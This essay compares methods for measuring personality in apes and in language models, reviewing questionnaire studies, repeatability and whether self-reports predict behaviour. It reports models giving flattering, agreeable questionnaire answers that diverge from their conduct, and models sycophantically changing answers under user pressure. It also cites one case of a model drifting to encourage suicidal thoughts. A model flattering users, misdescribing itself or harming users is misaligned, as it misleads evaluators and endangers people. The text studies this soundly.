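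Researchers could not study Nim's signing without interacting with him, and they have a similar problem with language models, which produce nothing until they receive input. Every observation of a model's character therefore includes a cue. The cue is especially strong in a personality inventory, because an item's wording often makes it obvious which answer an agreeable person would give.

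## Evidence from personality questionnaires

A chatbot fills in a personality questionnaire itself. Keepers fill it in for a chimpanzee, so the answers may reflect human ideas about personality. Researchers have tested how much of the trait structure found in apes comes from the raters. That test is hard to run on a language model, because the model has learned human ideas about personality from its training text.

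### Where human ideas enter animal ratings

The Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, one form for rating apes and monkeys, lists 54 adjectives with descriptions of behavior, like the one for "Fearful" mentioned earlier. Raters score each animal from 1, for little or none of the trait, to 7, for an extreme amount. According to *Chimpanzee Personality and the Arginine Vasopressin Receptor 1A Genotype*, the instructions tell raters not to discuss their ratings.

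Most of the form's adjectives come from research on human personality, according to *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire* (2017) by Alexander Weiss, a psychologist who helped develop the form. It keeps the 41 adjectives that King and Figueredo's questionnaire took from the human Big Five. Weiss and James King later added eleven more, ten of them from measures of human personality. Only two adjectives, "clumsy" and "autistic", come from descriptions of chimpanzee behavior.

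The list of items limits what a questionnaire study can find. The earliest version had only three items that reflected neuroticism in chimpanzees and two that reflected openness, and neither dimension appeared clearly in new groups of animals. Weiss and King suspected that the questionnaire was the cause and added items, which partly solved the problem. A critic could object that adding human items until a human dimension appears builds that dimension into the results. Weiss answers that two other teams found evidence of both dimensions in chimpanzees with questionnaires they had developed on different principles.

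Raters' beliefs about which traits go together can also affect their scores. A keeper who believes that curious animals are playful may see an orangutan investigate every new object and score it high on "playful" without having seen it play much. Researchers find dimensions by looking for adjectives whose scores rise and fall together across animals, so ratings like these would lead them to group "curious" with "playful" even if the two were unrelated in orangutans. Checking whether keepers agree would not reveal the problem if they all share the belief.

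### A test for projection

In 2012 Weiss and several colleagues tested whether the personality dimensions of chimpanzees and orangutans were such projections. They used ratings from 230 people at zoos and research centers in several countries, according to *New research suggests apes have human-like personalities* (2012), a news report that reprints the study's abstract. They separated what the animals contributed to the ratings from what the raters contributed.

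Weiss and his colleagues first corrected for each rater's tendency to score animals high or low. Suppose one keeper gives an orangutan 6 for "playful" but averages 5 on that item across all her animals, while another gives the same orangutan 4 and averages 3. Subtracting each keeper's average leaves +1 in both cases, so the keepers agree that this orangutan is a little more playful than average. Weiss and his colleagues found the familiar dimensions again in the corrected ratings.

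The researchers then did the reverse, removing what the animals contributed and leaving mainly the raters' habits and their disagreements about particular animals. If keepers were inferring playfulness from curiosity, a keeper who rated an animal as more curious than her colleagues did should also have rated it as more playful. The familiar dimensions should therefore have appeared in the disagreements, but the researchers found a different set. A third analysis, which let the raters' differences vary freely while looking for structure among the animals, again gave dimensions like the published ones.

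This is good evidence against projection, even of a belief that every keeper shares, because such a belief should also affect how keepers disagree about individual animals. The abstract also concludes that genetic and evolutionary kinship best explains the similarity between ape and human personality, but the test only indicates that the structure is in the animals, not how it got there.

*A Human Model for Primate Personality* (Weiss, 2017) reports that the raters' culture has little influence on the personality dimensions found in chimpanzees, and that closely related species differ in their dimensions. In orangutans, for instance, aspects of openness and conscientiousness merged into one dimension. If the structure came entirely from the raters, we would expect it to vary less between species.

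Researchers have also compared trait adjectives with items that describe specific acts. For impulsiveness in macaques, for example, raters judged both whether an animal "is impulsive" and whether it shakes trees or slaps others when it dislikes something. Weiss compared the two types of item in macaques and capuchin monkeys and found that raters agreed with each other about equally well on both, even though descriptions of acts leave less room for a rater's theories. In capuchins, items derived from observed behavior also produced dimensions much like those from the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire.

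### Same word, different trait

A dimension called extraversion may still differ between apes and people. Minkov argued in 2026 that it does, after counting how many questionnaire items belonged to the same dimension in humans and in great apes. The share was just below half at best and often about a third. He concluded that neither the Big Five as a whole nor its separate dimensions suit other species.

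In his reply, *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, Weiss (2026) says that comparative psychologists never claimed the dimensions were identical. He compares "extraversion" to "forelimb", a word that covers arms, wings and flippers, and calls such labels hypotheses. He also disputes the count. Minkov had treated "cool" as a sign of low extraversion because it means aloof in many human lists. The ape questionnaire defines it as calm and untroubled, which makes it a sign of low neuroticism, as it was in chimpanzees and orangutans.

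"Lazy" also changed factors. In people it suggests irresponsibility and goes with low conscientiousness, but in King and Figueredo's chimpanzees it went with low extraversion, probably because the raters were thinking only of lethargy. If they had simply carried over human associations, it would have stayed with low conscientiousness. This supports Weiss's point about projection, since the raters were describing apes, and Minkov's point about identity, since the word meant something narrower for an ape than for a person.

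### Giving human inventories to language models

Researchers could test whether keepers projected their own ideas onto apes because the raters and subjects were separate. They could compare many keepers' ratings of one ape, and one keeper's ratings of many apes. A chatbot that answers a personality questionnaire rates itself, so there is no other rater whose ideas researchers could remove from the results.

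The questionnaire items also fit chatbots less well than chimpanzees. King chose adjectives that could apply to chimpanzees and defined each one by what a chimpanzee might do. Studies of language models have mostly used inventories written for people, with statements such as "I am the life of the party". A chatbot doesn't go to parties, so it is unclear what a true answer would be.

The most thorough attempt to validate such inventories dealt with this by giving the model a persona. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models, including several versions of Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. They used two inventories that measure the Big Five, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, along with 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. The peer-reviewed version appeared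 in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

Each question began with an instruction to respond in a way that matched one of 50 short biographies, which had details such as "I like to remodel homes". It then gave one of five introductory phrases, the item, and the answer options in one of five formats. The researchers treated each of the 1,250 combinations of biography, phrase and format as a respondent. With 419 items, that came to 523,750 answers per model.

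The researchers ranked the answer options by how probable the model found each one as a continuation of the text, instead of asking it to write an answer. They also presented each item separately, so the model could not make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones.

### What the validation found

Reliability here means that a respondent's answers to the items on one scale are consistent. A respondent who agrees that she trusts people should tend to agree that she cooperates with them. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1, and a negative value means that answers that should agree tend to conflict. For the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the scales. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of instructions and suitable responses, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

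Serapio-García and colleagues also checked whether the two inventories agreed, since a respondent who scores high on extraversion in one should score high on it in the other. The base models failed this check almost completely.

| Model | Correlation between the two inventories, base version | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
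| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The highest average correlation between matching scales, 0.90, came from the largest tuned version of PaLM and from GPT-4o. Scores for different traits should also be distinct, so a trait's correlation with its counterpart in the other inventory had to exceed its correlations with the other traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed, with a gap of 0.48. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed because its matching scales correlated at 0.84 but its scores for different traits also correlated at about 0.56, a gap of only 0.28. Its agreeable respondents may have been conscientious and emotionally stable as well, so that respondents differed mainly in how pleasant they were overall.

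In the larger tuned models, personality scores correlated with the additional tests much as they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression. But those tests were also questionnaires, answered by the same respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized that this shared method could inflate the correlations, and also compared the personality scores with text the models wrote.

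### One model, many characters

When psychologists validate an inventory on people, the correlations describe differences among people, whereas in this study they describe differences among characters that one model was instructed to play. A comparable human study would have one person fill in the inventory 1,250 times, each time as somebody else. If her answers were reliable and the two inventories agreed, we would learn that she understood the items and kept her characters consistent, but very little about how agreeable she was.

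The 1,250 respondents also shared only 50 biographies, each used 25 times with a different phrase or answer format. The researchers reused each combination of biography, phrase and format for all the tests, so a format that made the model more likely to agree could in principle have affected both inventories.

This also suggests why the base models failed. They had no training in following instructions, so a command to respond like someone who remodels homes might have had little effect on them. Serapio-García and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They found that scores were more reliable and valid in models that did better on reading comprehension and reasoning tests, and they suspect that the same mechanisms underlie both.

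In a further experiment, the researchers used adjectives to describe a character at one of nine levels of a trait, from extremely low to extremely high, and gave the model the inventory again. In 11 of the 12 models, the scores followed the requested level closely. For the largest version of PaLM, moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted the typical score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 on the five-point scale. One network can produce almost any profile, so a profile describes the network together with its instructions.

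The study is therefore good evidence that large tuned models can portray a consistent personality, and the researchers claim little more than that when they call it "synthetic personality". The study doesn't establish that a chatbot has a trait when nobody has assigned it a character.

The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4o from 2024. Scores improved with size and instruction tuning, so current assistants might well do better on the same checks, but the improvement could come from better understanding or better role-play. Research on newer models has instead examined how much they know about the inventories.

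### Trait structure from word meaning

Some of the consistency that inventories measure comes from language. Someone who agrees that she is talkative will probably agree that she is the life of the party, partly because the statements mean similar things. Researchers have used embeddings to measure how well similarity of meaning predicts people's answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

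According to *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), Hommel and Arslan trained a general language model in several stages to relate personality items, after deleting words unrelated to the trait, such as adverbs of frequency. *semanticfa* (2026) reports the results of a preregistered test on new items. The model's predictions of the correlations between single items correlated at 0.59 with the observed values, and its predictions for whole scales correlated at 0.84. *semanticfa* also presents software that analyzes the structure of a questionnaire from the wording of its items, without any respondents.

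Items with opposite meanings are a problem for this approach, because "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" are about the same subject. For the whole-scale predictions, someone had to mark in advance which items were worded against the trait. In a similar project, Wulff and Mata avoided the problem by predicting only the strength of the relationship between items, not its direction.

Hommel and Arslan's model was also trained on people's answers to other items, so its success may not come from the items' meaning alone. Wulff and Mata's model was trained on answers too, in the form of observed correlations for about 200,000 pairs of items, according to *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025).

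*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) queried a language model about personality adjectives, using eight different wordings, and calculated how the adjectives were related. The resulting structure was highly similar to the one found in people's survey ratings, and it was clearer in the model's output than in the survey. However, the strength of the relationships between adjectives depended on the wording of the query, and in several queries the fourth and fifth dimensions overlapped considerably.

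These results have two possible explanations. Similar wording may lead people to answer statements similarly, in which case some personality structure is an artifact of language. Or the words may have become related because the traits they describe really do occur together in people. The second explanation fits what psychologists call the lexical hypothesis, the idea that language encodes the important differences between people. King's choice of adjectives for chimpanzees goes back to research in that tradition.

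For humans, Weiss cites independent evidence from twin studies, in which shared genetic influences accounted for the clustering of related traits. He takes these studies to rule out similar wording and folk theories as the explanation. He acknowledges that primate researchers have no equivalent because apes don't rate themselves, so the researchers needed the test for projection.

Word meaning alone could explain a language model's questionnaire results. A simple program could store a list of which items concern sociability, kindness and other traits, pick a random level of each trait for each of 1,250 imaginary respondents, and answer every item accordingly. Its scales would be perfectly reliable, the two inventories would agree, and different traits would stay distinct. The program would pass the main checks without being sociable or kind. Real models are far more complicated, but the example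 shows that these checks can't distinguish a trait from a good grasp of what the items mean.

### How well models know the tests

Published inventories are widely available online, often with their scoring rules. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured 21 models' knowledge of four of them: the Big Five Inventory and questionnaires on values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

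| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the test's name and the item's number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a generic description of the trait |
| Supply an item's missing keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No true baseline |
| Say which dimension an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on the Big Five Inventory |
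| Say how many points each answer earns (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that earns a requested score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

The models matched items to dimensions almost perfectly, as measured by F1, which penalizes both missed matches and wrong ones. The strongest models could also produce a requested score nearly every time, but some recent models were less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed by 0.47 points on average, and GPT-4.1 nano missed by 1.21, which isn't much better than guessing.

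Han and colleagues call all of this contamination, meaning that the models had seen the tests during training. The evidence that the models memorized the wording is weaker than that term suggests. On average, the items they wrote out were no closer to the originals than a generic description of the trait would be. GPT-5's items were considerably closer, and it has probably memorized much of the actual text, but many of the other models may not have.

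Someone who has never seen the test can match an item to its dimension. Anyone given the names of the five dimensions would match "I see myself as someone who is talkative" to extraversion, and could guess without seeing the scoring rules that strong agreement earns the highest score. The near-perfect F1 may therefore have the same source as the results on word meaning. Which explanation is right hardly matters for interpreting a model's scores, because either way the model can identify what the item is about and which answer counts as agreeable.

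### Knowing a test and using the knowledge

Models that know what a questionnaire measures don't necessarily draw on that knowledge when they answer it. A psychologist who has spent years scoring the Big Five Inventory knows what every item measures and could produce any profile on request, but when she fills it in for herself, she may still answer honestly and get accurate scores.

The experiment on requested scores is like asking a person to fake a personality profile. It shows what a model can do on instruction, which is a capability in Summerfield and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't show how the model answers when nobody names a score. To show that knowledge of the test drives the ordinary answers, a researcher would need a comparison that varies only that knowledge. For example, scores on a famous inventory might differ from scores on newly written items about the same behavior. Even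 that comparison would detect only memory of the particular test, because a model can work out what a new item measures from its meaning.

A model that recognizes what a questionnaire item is asking can game it by choosing the agreeable answer, whether or not the model is agreeable. This makes its answers weaker evidence of its personality.

### Flattering answers

People who fill in personality questionnaires often present themselves as better than they are, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Chatbots that haven't been assigned a character sometimes give answers that look similar. Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, gave a 120-item questionnaire to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They varied the randomness of the answers and, in half the runs, added a line telling the model to answer as if it were a person.

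On a five-point scale, GPT-4 scored about 4.2 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness and 2.2 on neuroticism. Mixtral was a little more extreme in the same directions. The profiles were also fairly stable. Adding the line about being a person never moved a score by more than about a third of a point, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 differed by about a point and a half on agreeableness. These results support a general claim about how each model answers questionnaires, and they are better evidence of a model's default behavior than the results from the study with assigned characters.

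Most people would like to seem kind, diligent and calm, so the models' answers could reflect socially desirable responding. Sorokovikova and colleagues did not test for this, and other explanations fit as well. The inventory may have measured a real tendency to be considerate, or only the considerate manner that raters reward in post-training. A job applicant flatters herself because she wants the job, but a model needs no such motive if training has made the flattering answer the most probable one.

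Chatbots do not always describe themselves flatteringly. When Sorokovikova and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, it scored about 2.7 on agreeableness, below the midpoint of the scale, and close to the middle on the other traits. Serapio-García and colleagues also tested this version and found excellent reliability and close agreement between its results on two personality inventories. It could portray distinct characters very consistently, but its answers about itself produced a nearly flat profile. The flat profile might mean that the model has no strong tendencies, or only that its training discouraged answers that would show any.

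Items whose flattering answer is false would help separate the explanations. For example, a chatbot without memory between conversations cannot truthfully agree that it always remembers what people told it last week, even though agreeing would make it seem considerate. If it agrees anyway, its agreement with "I am kind to people" should count for less as evidence that it is kind.

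## Evidence from behavior across situations

The prediction claim doesn't depend on where a trait came from. It holds for a chatbot that picked up its courtesy from human writing if the chatbot stays courteous with abusive users, in Finnish, and a hundred messages into a conversation. Inventory answers cannot establish this, because filling in an inventory is only one kind of behavior. Animal researchers' standard measure of behavioral consistency also works for chatbots, but only after someone decides what counts as one individual.

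### Repeatability

The measure is repeatability, the share of all the variation in a behavior that comes from differences between individuals. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* gives the usual formula:

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

The variance between individuals measures how far apart their averages are, and the variance within individuals measures how much each one fluctuates around its own average. Repeatability is 1 if individuals differ and each always behaves the same way, and 0 if knowing which individual you are watching doesn't help you predict its behavior.

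Animal behavior is less repeatable than the word "personality" might suggest. *Repeatability and consistency of individual behaviour*, a study of harvest mice, cites an average repeatability of 0.37 from a meta-analysis, and *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* cites averages of about 0.4 and 0.48 from two meta-analyses. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored people's posts on 26 psychological dimensions and found an even lower figure, with 26–28% of the variance lying between persons. A chatbot therefore does not need a repeatability near 1 to compare well with an animal or a person.

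Now suppose that researchers score the warmth of several chatbots' replies in many conversations. The variance between the chatbots' averages is 0.2, and the variance among conversations with the same chatbot is 0.6. The researchers then instruct the models to play a range of characters, from a devoted nurse to a sneering landlord, and treat each character as an individual, whichever model plays it. (All the numbers are invented.)

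| What counts as an individual | Variance between | Variance within | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| Persona | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.90 |

Both figures are correct. The first means that the choice of chatbot is a weak predictor of how warm the next conversation will be, and the second means that the assigned character is a strong one. Reporting only the 0.90 could give the impression that chatbots have steadier personalities than most animals, when the figure mainly measures how well models follow a character description.

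Averaging over several conversations can give useful predictions even when repeatability is low. Repeatability is also the expected correlation between two measurements of the same individuals, so at 0.25 a single conversation predicts the next one poorly. The expected correlation between two averages of *n* conversations each is *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*), where *R* is the repeatability of a single conversation. For ten conversations at 0.25, that is 2.5 / 3.25, or 0.77. This is one reason a keeper's rating, which draws on years of observation, can predict better than a single test.

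Repeatability can also be low when every individual is highly consistent, if they all behave alike. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, 20 times per dilemma. Each dilemma had two possible courses of action. Even where ten human judges split evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. But single answers from ten models of different families also agreed at least 83% of the time. A tendency that all chatbots share is not a trait, even though it is easy to predict, because the individuals do not differ on it.

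### Model, persona or conversation

In a chimpanzee study, the individual is easy to identify because each animal has one body and one history. For a chatbot, there are at least three candidates. The individual could be the model, which is the network whose parameters stay the same between conversations, the persona, which several models could play, or the single conversation, since a chatbot without memory starts each one afresh.

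The choice also affects what counts as a situation. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to be curt. If the model is the individual, the instruction is part of its circumstances, like the aggressive neighbor that makes a chimpanzee hang back. If the persona is the individual, the instruction has produced a different individual.

Some people think a model only plays roles and has no character of its own, so calling it agreeable because its assistant is agreeable is like calling an actor indecisive because he plays Hamlet. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned characters to models and found that the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-report scores and 89.5% in observers' ratings, while the choice of model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%. The researchers chose personas that differed in intensity, which guarantees a large variance between them, so these figures support the view less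 than they seem to. Without an assigned persona, the models' behavior was unstable.

Personas are also less repeatable when models write freely. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured seven language features in three text samples per persona. Average repeatability ranged from 0.505 for the most consistent model to 0.166 for the least, so even when the persona is treated as the individual, repeatability depends on which model plays it.

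The main reply to the role-play view is that post-training gives a model a default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) accepts that a model can play many characters, but says post-training makes it adept at one of them, the Assistant. But the paper also describes a conversation in which a model drifted away from this default and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting the model's internal activity kept it closer to the Assistant.

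If a model's default personality were just one role among many, the model should be able to drop it as easily as adopt it. Older models could not always do so. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B to write as people with specified levels of each Big Five trait. Most of the models sounded emotionally stable even when told to be highly neurotic, and several sounded agreeable when told not to be. The program that judged the texts was least accurate on neuroticism and found no sign of it in nearly half of the texts, so it may have missed some of the anxiety. Even so, the models' errors leaned toward the calm, kind manner that developers reward.

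Models can also differ from one another in ways unrelated to an assigned role. Kriegmair (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated two differences in how models rate the same words. A model may give higher ratings overall, which is a response habit. It may also rate particular words differently from other models, which is closer to individuality. The second kind of difference accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, more than chance would produce. This share is modest and concerns word ratings rather than conduct, but it is a reason to keep considering the model a possible individual.

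The model in its default character is probably the most useful unit to study for predicting how a particular chatbot will behave. Researchers have to estimate its repeatability from conversations that vary as real ones do, including those in which a company's instructions or a difficult user pull it away from that character.

### Asking the same question again

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality scores stay the same when a test is repeated. Sixty people filled in a 60-item Big Five inventory twice, two weeks apart. The correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from 0.76 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. Four models, ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered the inventory 100 times. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models' scores varied more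 than people's and lacked their long-term stability.

The two sets of results are hard to compare because the human figures are correlations across 60 people and the model figures are variances within each model. If the four models are treated as individuals, the published averages and variances give a rough repeatability of about 0.76 for extraversion and between 0.87 and 0.96 for the other traits, similar to the human correlations. On agreeableness, for example, DeepSeek and GPT-4o averaged about 57 out of 60 and the two small models about 40, with little variation from run to run.

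The calculation does not show that the models are as stable as people. Four models are far too few to represent a population, and the researchers chose them to differ in size. The 100 runs used the same prompt, whereas people retested after two weeks are in a different mood and different circumstances. The calculation supports a summary claim about how each model answers one inventory, but the study's own data cast doubt on any broader claim.

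Some scores changed a lot when the researchers reworded the items. One version asked respondents to complete each statement with a word from "never" to "always". On this version, Llama's conscientiousness rose from about 35 to 46, GPT-4o's fell from 55 to 49, and DeepSeek's changed by less than three points. The same version gave reliable scores in people. The researchers also report that the traits models showed while playing roles depended on the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues count this as instability, but we would also expect it if each model's default traits showed through its roles.

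Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found even greater sensitivity in eight models, most of them small. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 62% of answers to the Big Five Inventory, and using different instructions changed 37%. A person who agreed that she was talkative would be unlikely to disagree just because the options were reversed. When the researchers replaced self-description with multiple-choice questions about concrete situations, changing the order altered only about a third of the answers, which is still a lot for a change unrelated to personality.

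The same study allows a test of consistency across situations. For each personality description, such as preferring sociable hobbies, Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios and counted how often a model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait. On agreeableness, the models made the same kind of choice in all five scenarios for only 12% of descriptions, and split three to two for 52%. Coin flips would give about 6% and 63%, so the models were only a little more consistent than chance. On narcissism, they made the same kind of choice in all five scenarios for 61% of descriptions.

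Behaving differently in different situations is not in itself a defect. A kind person, for example, does not grant every request. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was significantly more agreeable than GPT-3.5 across all the questions combined. A model's average can therefore be distinctive even if nobody could predict its choice in a given scenario. Similarly, average behavior over ten conversations is a better predictor than behavior in one.

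### Do inventory scores predict conduct?

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire, then tested their behavior. In a card game, the models decided how many cards to turn over, knowing that some would lose them points. Another task measured whether they linked names associated with different social groups to good or bad words. To test honesty, the researchers checked whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it gave a similar figure when asked again. To test sycophancy, they repeated a moral dilemma the model had already answered, added a user's opposing opinion, and checked whether the model changed its answer.

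Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% for guessing. Among individual models, only Qwen 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. When the models were then instructed to be agreeable, their inventory answers changed so much that it was easy to tell from them which models had received the instruction, but their sycophancy mostly did not change.

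The design made a link hard to find because, for each model, the analysis compared 27 runs that differed only in the default instructions, the amount of randomness and the random seed. This is like rating one chimpanzee 27 times and asking whether it acted more timidly on the days when its rating was slightly higher. Post-training had also made the models' self-descriptions steadier, which left even less variation for the inventory to predict. A weak result among runs of one model therefore doesn't rule out differences in behavior between models with high and low agreeableness scores. Sycophancy is also a doubtful sign of agreeableness, since a kind person can hold firm on a moral question.

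Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether differences between models in self-ratings matched differences in their advice. They rewrote questionnaire items as statements about advice. For example, an item about trying to see the other side when you are upset with someone became a recommendation that other people do this. The models rated their agreement with these statements and then gave advice in dilemmas built from them. The analysis used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that a model could not simply follow an obvious norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most chose the impulsive option more than half the time. For each trait, the models' self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked in their advice.

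This is stronger evidence against the inventories than the earlier study provided, because the individuals compared are different models and each statement closely matches the behavior tested. But the behavior is still advice. A model that tells a user to book a holiday before checking her savings may be careless with other people's money without being impulsive itself, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can be impulsive at all.

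### Better questions, and separate conversations

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20, while people's intentions for a specific task correlate with their behavior at about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked models about their intentions for the task itself, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

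| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one setup against behavior in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the task-specific questions predicted honesty, risk-taking and sycophancy about as well as they do in people, based on correlations averaged over the models. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even when the model's answers were still in the conversation. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three showed a significant correlation, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

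In separate conversations, the link between self-report and sycophancy disappeared. The last column shows that a model's sycophancy after the questionnaire was unrelated to its sycophancy without it, apparently because being asked about a behavior pushed the model toward that behavior. Testing only within a single conversation would have made this response to the questions look like a disposition. For Qwen 235B, the most human-like model in the earlier study, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14 when the conversations were separate. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link overall.

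Implicit bias, by contrast, was almost the same in both setups, so it seems to be a property of the model rather than of the conversation. But the stronger a model's stated intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers tended to be. Its self-description was still informative about its behavior, but taking it at face value would have led to the opposite prediction.

The researchers also assigned 30 characters to each model to test whether a clear identity would make its behavior match its self-descriptions. The characters made the self-descriptions steadier in three-quarters of cases, but they did not restore the link between self-report and behavior in any model that had lost it.

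All these experiments used staged exchanges, and none followed a chatbot's work with real users. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite other research to support their expectation that dispositions persist in longer interactions, but the drift that *The Assistant Axis* describes is a reason to test this.

### When a changed character changes conduct

Personality instructions can change more than how a model describes itself. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) told five models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, to answer as someone with a certain level of a Big Five trait. They then compared the models' scores on standard tests with and without the instruction. The paper reports that low conscientiousness lowered scores by 20–40 percentage points on safety tests and substantially on a test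 of general knowledge. High extraversion lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 4.6 to 9.4 points but had little effect on general knowledge.

This is good evidence that a persona can change behavior beyond the inventory, and it qualifies the finding that personas change only what models write about themselves. The two studies used different instructions and tasks. The agreeable persona could affect answers to moral dilemmas only indirectly, whereas the low-conscientiousness prompt described the model as "extremely irresponsible", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", so a model that gave careless answers was following its instructions.

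A prompt that combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism cut GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral judgments by 26.4 points but its general knowledge score by less than 3. If low conscientiousness alone makes a model bad at general knowledge, it is unclear why adding two more traits should largely restore its score. The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the trait. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single prompt format and that small changes to it could shift performance considerably.

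The experiment supports predictions about assigned personas, at least extreme ones, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot's ordinary character. If a model makes mistakes when told to be careless, it does not follow that, among chatbots given no such instruction, those with lower conscientiousness scores make more mistakes.

### What a mismatch shows

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence about personality: self-reports, observers' ratings, and records of behavior. Animal research has only the last two. When keepers' ratings don't match an animal's behavior, researchers doubt the ratings or the test, as Burns did with the novel-object test for guppies. They do not conclude that the animal is inconsistent, because it gave no self-report for its behavior to contradict.

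The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose inventory scores do not match its conduct. The mismatch undermines the inventory as a predictor of conduct and is evidence against any single state that is supposed to produce both. The conduct itself may still be consistent. If a model gave agreeable answers to a questionnaire but was blunt in every conversation, bluntness could reasonably count as one of its traits. Humans show similar mismatches. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites research in which people's self-reports and behavioral measures of the same quality correlated at only 0 to about 0.20.

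Animal personality ratings have passed a harder test than any of these inventories has. Staff ratings of nervousness in infant macaques predicted how long the animals froze in front of a stranger years later, a very different situation from the one staff had observed. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to have people rate it after reading many of its ordinary conversations, then check whether the ratings predict its behavior in a new kind of situation.

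Even in animals, consistency in one behavior does not guarantee consistency across several. In zebra finches, individual traits were repeatable over the long term, but the correlations between traits were not. The chatbot results look similar. The models gave nearly the same advice each time they were given the same dilemma, and showed nearly the same implicit bias in both setups, but their agreeableness varied widely between scenarios. Predictions about a chatbot are therefore most reliable when the new situation closely resembles one in which people have already observed it, and least reliable when the only link between the situations is a trait word such as "agreeable".

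## Experiments that separate imitation from disposition

To separate imitation from disposition, researchers need experiments in which extrapolating from text would produce a different result than a disposition formed some other way. Schulz and Scheuber worked out how to do this for a related problem. Researchers have called language models anxious, depressed or addicted after giving them a distressing story to read or a losing game to play. The models may have entered a state that works like the human one, or they may only have continued the text the way human writing typically would.

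An experimenter induces these states, whereas a chatbot is already agreeable before users meet it. But developers made it agreeable, so we can treat their training as the experiment. The untreated copy that Schulz and Scheuber ask for is then the same model without that training, and researchers should check whether the two differ in conduct or only in questionnaire scores. The difference should also persist in a new conversation with nothing carried over. A trait must persist in this way, but an induced state can be real without doing so, as with a psychosis brought on by amphetamines that ends within days of stopping the drug. Schulz and Scheuber also ask for a test between rival theories of the human process, but that matters only for the same-kind claim.

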